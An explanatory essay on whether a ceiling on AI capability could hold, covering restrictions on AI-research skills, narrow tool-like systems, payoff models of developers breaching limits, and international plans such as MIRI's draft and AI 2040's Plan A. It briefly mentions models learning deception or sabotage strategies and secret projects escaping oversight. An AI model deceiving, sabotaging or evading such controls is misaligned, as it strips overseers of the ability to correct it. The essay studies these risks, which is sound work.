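For self-improvement, the most important ceiling would be one on the ability to do AI research. If systems could write software, prove theorems and help scientists but could not design better AI, people would get much of the benefit while keeping control of the improvement loop. Whether this is possible depends on which of the skills needed for AI research a developer could still restrict after allowing a system to write any ordinary software and prove any theorem.

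| Skill | Permitted work that also builds it | What the developer could withhold |
|---|---|---|
| Writing and debugging training code | Any large software project | Very little |
| The mathematics of learning | Proving theorems in statistics and optimisation | Very little |
| Making calculations run faster on chips | Speeding up any demanding program | Details of particular chips |
| Designing and interpreting experiments | Finding the cause of software faults | Examples from machine learning |
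| Knowing earlier AI research | Reading about computing and statistics | Papers, code and internal reports |
| Judging which ideas will work at large scale | Little | Results of large training runs |

The first three skills can hardly be separated from the permitted work. A system that can make a weather simulation run twice as fast can probably do the same for a training program, since both speedups can be measured with a timer. Much of machine learning is also ordinary numerical programming, so a user could, without mentioning AI, ask for a program that predicts the next item in a sequence more accurately.

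A developer could try to keep a system from doing AI research by filtering AI papers and code out of its training data. Chen, Tucker and colleagues suggest removing some AI research from training data to keep models from learning strategies for deception or sabotage. Such a filter would not be a reliable way to prevent AI research. The system could read the papers through a search tool, and it might rediscover simpler ideas by itself, since many of the improvements in Barnett's study took only a few chips to develop. The Rust experiment is also discouraging, because AI code has even more in common with ordinary software than Rust has with other programming languages.

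The best candidates for withholding from a system are the results of large training runs and the judgment that researchers develop from them. A system can't reliably deduce whether a method will still work at a thousand times the scale. Companies keep many of these results secret, and a system without access to thousands of chips can't produce them. Lambert's doubts about whether AI can acquire good research judgment, discussed earlier, are also some reason to think such a ceiling could hold.

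These limits cover information and chips, but the system's general ability to do research would keep rising. If a developer gave the company's records and a large cluster to a system that had never worked on AI, the system might soon become a capable AI researcher. In practice, a ceiling on AI research would depend on controlling compute and who may use which model. It is easier to enforce those controls than to keep a system ignorant of a subject so close to ordinary programming.

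### Systems that are narrow by design

Developers could build systems that never become general agents, instead of removing one ability from a general system. K. Eric Drexler's *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019) describes a future in which AI consists of many services, each of which performs a bounded task, such as translating a document or designing a part, with limited time and resources. Together the services could do almost anything a general agent could.

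Drexler's design limits each system's goals but does not limit AI research. Some of the systems develop other systems, so the collection can improve itself quickly. People could leave those systems out, but they would need a separate rule to keep anyone from adding them.

Aguirre proposes "Tool AI", which may have one or two of high autonomy, broad generality and superhuman intelligence, but not all three. A highly autonomous system with superhuman intelligence that could do only AI research would pass this test because it lacks generality, but it could build a successor with all three properties. Aguirre expects AI that matches human AI researchers to lead to runaway progress, and relies on compute caps and other regulation to prevent that progress.

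Yoshua Bengio and co-authors proposed a non-agentic "Scientist AI" in 2025. One part would form theories to explain data, and another would use those theories to answer questions, giving a probability for each answer. The system would have no goals of its own and take no actions in the world. This removes one reason for an AI to seek more power, but the system's knowledge could grow without limit in every field, including AI research.

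It would also be easy to turn such a system into an agent. A short program could ask it which action is most likely to achieve a goal, carry out that action, report the result and ask again. Whether the whole system is an agent depends on the scaffold around the model as well as the model itself, and anyone who can use the model freely can change the scaffold.

Commercial pressure makes that change likely. Aguirre writes that companies hope to capture a large share of the world's $100 trillion annual output by automating human work, and a system that waits for instructions at every step automates less of it. Gwern Branwen argued in the 2016 essay *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* that agents also learn better, because they can choose which data to collect and which experiments to run. If that is right, a company that restricted itself to tools would fall behind in model quality as well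 as sales.

Aguirre proposes changing the incentives. Developers of systems that combine all three properties would face strict liability, meaning they would pay for any harm even if they had been careful, while makers of more limited systems would get legal protection. This could make narrow products more attractive where a general agent offers only a small advantage. It would probably have less effect in AI research, where a company may expect a large lead over its rivals long before anyone can show harm.

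Cheaper methods of restricting models could also help. Anthropic's *An off switch for dual-use knowledge in AI models* says that training a separate model on filtered data for each kind of customer would be prohibitively expensive. Anthropic and its partner AE Studio tested an alternative that adds a removable module for each sensitive domain and lets only that module learn from text about the domain. With four modules, one training run yields 16 versions of a model. In tests on models with up to 5 billion weights, deleting a module worked about as well as filtering the data. The researchers have not used the method in any of Anthropic's products, and they acknowledge that some abilities may be too entangled with general knowledge to separate.

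Removable modules would let a company sell restricted models at little extra cost. But the company would still own the complete model, and its own researchers would have the strongest reason to leave every module switched on.

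## Whether competing developers could keep a ceiling

A ceiling also has to hold when the developers who keep it have incentives to raise it. In July 2026, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies wrote that companies and countries are under "intense competitive pressure" not to slow down alone. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) compares this situation to the prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does what is best for itself and both end up worse off.

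### The incentive to pass the limit

Suppose developers A and B have both reached an agreed limit, and each can either stop there or pass it. The table gives invented payoffs, with A's first.

| | B stops | B passes |
|---|---|---|
| A stops | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| A passes | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

If B stops, A gets 5 by passing and 3 by stopping. If B passes, A gets 1 by passing and 0 by stopping. A therefore does better by passing whatever B does, and so does B. Both pass and get 1 each, although each would have got 3 if both had stopped.

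Penalties can change this if someone can detect a breach. Suppose inspectors detect a breach with probability p, and the developer responsible then loses 4 points. Passing the ceiling alone is worth 5 − 4p on average, which is less than 3 if p is above 50%. Above that level, each developer does better by stopping, whatever the other does. If the penalty doubles to 8 points, a detection rate above 25% is enough.

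Inspection can also deter a breach without a formal penalty, because it lets B respond by passing the limit too. Suppose the payoffs are monthly and the developers compete for two years. A gets 24 × 3 = 72 points if both keep the limit. If A passes it and B follows after m months, A gets 5m + (24 − m), which exceeds 72 only if m is more than 12. B can therefore deter A by responding within a year. But if A's new system speeds up A's research, B may never catch up, and even a short delay in detecting the breach could be too long.

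The payoffs also depend on how dangerous the developers think it is to pass the limit. Suppose the risk created by a breach lowers both developers' payoffs by 3, whichever of them passes. Passing alone is then worth only 2, so A prefers to stop if B stops. But if B passes, A does better to pass too, getting −2 instead of −3. Developers who agree that passing is dangerous therefore mainly need assurance that the others will stop, while those who doubt it also need a penalty. *Does intelligence need a hard cap?* (Newton, 2026) describes such a disagreement between laboratory leaders, who say a catastrophe could come as soon as 2027, and the US government, which has at times encouraged companies to go faster.

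### How a ceiling kept by one developer erodes

A ceiling that one country keeps alone will limit the world's best AI only until another country catches up. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If China paused too but nobody enforced the limit elsewhere, the next developer would probably need a couple of years. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?*, by a critic of the AI Futures Project, puts the American lead at perhaps eight months, and Parrack's *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* (2026) puts it at a few months. These rough estimates are close to one another. The leading American companies are also only a few months apart, so one that stopped alone would soon fall behind even without foreign competition.

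Theft could close the gap much faster. Anyone who copies a model's weights gets the finished model without paying to train it. Parrack warns that China or another state could erase much or all of the American lead overnight by stealing weights or research secrets, and that companies are not on track to protect themselves against theft by a state.

Rivals can also copy a public model legally or semi-legally by training their own model on its answers, which is called distillation. The programmer Simon Willison reports that Anthropic has called for a crackdown on "industrial-scale distillation operations". Distillation mainly helps a rival reach the level of the model it copies, so the rival can save its own compute for going further. The AI Futures Project points out that if American companies slowed down, Chinese companies would slow down too, because they would have weaker models to copy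 and worse methods to steal. How much they slowed would depend on how much of their progress comes from copying.

Open-weight models cause a more lasting problem because nobody can recall them after release. The best ones are Chinese and some months behind the frontier. *A short summary of AI 2040* quotes the AI Futures Project's concern that a secret project could use such a model to start an intelligence explosion. In the group's default forecast, AI goes from outperforming top experts to superintelligence in only two months.

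Research ideas spread through papers and through staff who change jobs. If algorithmic efficiency triples each year, as Scher and colleagues assume, a developer with a ninth of the leader's compute could match the leader's current models in two years, provided it learned the same methods. A developer with a hundredth of the compute could do so in a little over four years. Progress can also come in jumps. The transformer alone reduced the compute needed by a factor of 7.2, equivalent to about two years of ordinary progress.

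### What companies and their staff have supported

The July letter, "Pacing the Frontier", asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for slowing down, but did not ask anyone to slow down immediately. Mowshowitz reprints it in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier* and notes that OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed it. In an early count, the signatories made up about 9.8% of Anthropic's employees, 3.3% of OpenAI's and 1.9% of Google DeepMind's.

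The signatories disagreed about how far a slowdown should go. Micah Carroll of OpenAI thought an indefinite ban on AI development might become necessary. Another OpenAI employee, who posts as viemccoy, opposed a permanent pause and a world of "endless unachievable gates". Nate Soares of MIRI thought the letter played down the danger. The letter is good evidence that many staff want the option of slowing down, but weak evidence that they would support a ceiling.

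Support for a ceiling was more explicit in October at The Curve, an annual conference in Berkeley for AI executives, nonprofit leaders and officials. Newton heard several speakers say that people may want to limit how intelligent future systems can become, which could amount to a ban on superhuman AI. The speakers gave few details, and the conference's rules prevented Newton from naming them. Newton adds that no company or country could impose such a limit alone, that the means to enforce one do not exist, and that the US government actively opposes such restrictions.

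Altman now talks about how far improvement may go as well as how fast. According to *Sam Altman says the singularity is near* (Stanciuc, 2026), he said in December that developers would need shared limits on both, and called this a regretful conclusion for someone who naturally favours faster technology.

The White House has so far preferred self-regulation. At the end of September, President Trump and six companies signed the "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities". The companies were Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI (Duball, *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*). The accord calls for internal controls, independent audits and board oversight, but it is voluntary (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). Trump called it "almost like a constitution" (The Jerusalem Post, *Donald Trump,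 tech moguls, release AI deal following White House luncheon*). In the payoff example, audits could raise the chance of detecting a breach, but a company that broke a "morally binding" promise would mainly risk its reputation.

Companies may also break the law if they agree on a limit among themselves. American antitrust law restricts agreements between competitors to limit output, and a promise not to build better models could count as one. Newton thinks an antitrust waiver for cooperation on safety might be worthwhile, despite fears that it would help the leading companies consolidate power. A limit imposed by law would largely avoid this problem, because companies would be following a public rule rather than a private agreement.

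### Two plans for an international agreement

MIRI's draft agreement, by Scher and colleagues, would cap training compute and restrict research, and relies on a coalition led by the United States and China. Members would look for secret research through intelligence gathering, interviews with researchers and protection for whistleblowers. Scher and colleagues think this is feasible because probably only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the necessary skills. Penalties would start with diplomatic pressure and economic sanctions, and countries could then disrupt a forbidden project by other means. Scher and colleagues accept that governments do not yet have the political will for such an agreement, and propose building up to it in stages.

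The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, published in July 2026, describes a less restrictive agreement called Plan A, which would delay superintelligence until 2040. Scott Alexander, who wrote some of the text, explains it in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A*. The United States and China would find an estimated 98.5% of existing chips and move them to data centres that both countries could inspect. Companies would keep training models under a capability limit that the two countries raised together. In the mid-2030s, they would pause at about the level of the most brilliant humans and use those systems for roughly ten years to work on alignment and other problems.

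The hidden 1.5% of chips could still support a secret project. The AI Futures Project calculates that such a project would need more than a decade to start an intelligence explosion, but better algorithms could shorten that time. If they tripled the chips' productivity every year, the hidden chips could do as much after four years as all the chips could at the start. Plan A is meant to slow such progress, but *AI 2040 transparency plan* also recommends making almost all algorithms and experiments public, which would give a secret project access to new methods.

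Plan A's main penalty is "mutually assured compute destruction". China would build its new data centres in Canada and the United States would build its own in Mongolia, where the rival could reach them by force. If the agreement collapsed, each country would destroy its chips to keep the other from seizing them. The critic in *Is it Actually a Deal?* objects that experts may disagree about whether an AI project is dangerous, whereas a nuclear missile launch shows up on radar. A country might also end the agreement for unrelated reasons, for example if its rival's economy depended more on chips. These objections are serious because a penalty deters cheating only if countries expect it after a breach and not otherwise.

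If the destruction failed, Plan A could make a breakdown more dangerous. Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder* points out that the two countries would accumulate huge amounts of compute while holding back software, which could greatly speed up an intelligence explosion. MIRI's draft also lets countries keep their existing chips, though Scher and colleagues acknowledge that dismantling the chips and their supply chain would be safer, since a country that broke the agreement might then need a decade or more to rebuild.

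Inspections also raise privacy concerns. The same critic of Plan A fears that equipment for monitoring data centres would let governments read nearly everything people do with AI. Astral Codex Ten's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State* rejects the idea that chip tracking amounts to such surveillance. But Plan A involves both tracking where chips are and reading what they process, and the second reveals much more.

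### China and the cost of holding back

Many American companies and officials fear that slowing down would let China take the lead. Parrack, writing for the research group Forethought, replies that the United States could slow down without losing its lead because it has about nine times as much AI compute as China. One leading American company may have 3.5 times as much compute as a Chinese counterpart, which Parrack estimates would let it do research 1.9 times as fast with models of equal ability.

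That estimate implies that research speed grows roughly with the square root of compute. Suppose the Chinese company spends 64% of its compute on capability research, as in Larsen and Dean's example, and the American company obeys their proposed 15% cap. The American company would then have 0.15 × 3.5 / 0.64 = 0.82 times as much research compute as the Chinese company, and its research would be about 9% slower. If the estimate is right, the American company would therefore lose little ground to this rival under such a cap.

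Parrack also argues that slowing down may set a developer back less than it seems, because accidents cause delays too. Failed training runs, forced pauses and a cancelled release have delayed OpenAI by weeks to months. The argument would be weaker if export controls failed, or if China pooled its compute and the United States could not.

Parrack's argument supports a limit on the speed of AI development better than it supports a ceiling on capability. A country with more compute can slow down and still keep pace with a rival, but if it stops for good, the rival will eventually pass it. In that case, the United States could run many more AI systems than China, but China's might be more capable.

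A lasting ceiling would therefore need China's agreement. The AI Futures Project expects China to want a deal because it is losing the AI race. The critic of Plan A doubts this, since China leads in batteries, electricity and industrial robots and may not feel threatened by an eight-month gap in AI. One of the plan's authors replied that China would have less reason to want a deal if it caught up, but the United States would have more.

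Other opponents care more about what people would lose. Axios reports that roughly 40% of the stock market is tied to expectations about AI, so a credible ceiling could cost investors money even before it took effect. A permanent ceiling would also rule out any medical or scientific advance that required more capable AI. Alexander accepts that blocking technology has usually turned out badly, but argues that Plan A would still bring enormous growth and new cures. His argument depends on the permitted AI being as useful as the plan assumes.

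### Whether a rising limit is easier to keep

Plan A's limit rises partly because the plan treats any agreement as unlikely to last. Alexander notes that New START, which limited American and Russian nuclear weapons, expired in 2026, and that the nuclear agreement with Iran lasted barely two years. Better chips and algorithms would also eventually make dangerous training runs too small for inspectors to find.

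A rising limit also reduces the temptation to cheat, because developers can expect to reach higher levels legally. In the payoff example, suppose this expectation raises the value of stopping together from 3 points to 4. With a 4-point penalty, a detection rate just above 25%, instead of 50%, would then deter a breach.

This benefit shrinks when the limit stops rising. Plan A's long pause would come when systems could already do excellent AI research, so a country that cheated might gain a decisive lead within months. A low, fixed limit such as MIRI's keeps developers further from that point, but leaves them less progress to look forward to. In *A short summary of AI 2040*, the AI Futures Project says a complete stop would plausibly collapse within about a decade. It would prefer a stop if the agreement were stable and the danger from more capable systems outweighed their help with safety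 research.

Someone also has to decide when to raise the limit. Constantin reports that OpenAI leaves society to decide how far AI should exceed human intelligence. Under MIRI's draft, a council that starts with only the United States and China would govern the agreement. Scher and colleagues suggest lifting the restrictions only after alignment researchers have had years of successful results and experts agree that their methods work on superintelligence.

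Plan A has no formal procedure for settling disagreements. In one scene, a Chinese company finds a way for models to keep learning while they work, and American regulators want to ban it. The two presidents bargain and threaten each other until they agree on a ban. The critic argues that countries would hesitate to put their economies at each other's mercy without knowing how they would resolve such disputes. The author who replied said that the group had debated how much structure to impose, would welcome a better design, and still thought the plan was better than no agreement.

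If two countries jointly control a limit, either can preserve it as long as raising it requires both to agree. A limit that expires unless both renew it is less secure, because either country can end it by refusing. Giving each country a veto over every change would protect a limit on measured capability, but it would weaken a compute cap, because the cap has to be lowered as algorithms improve and one country could block the reductions.
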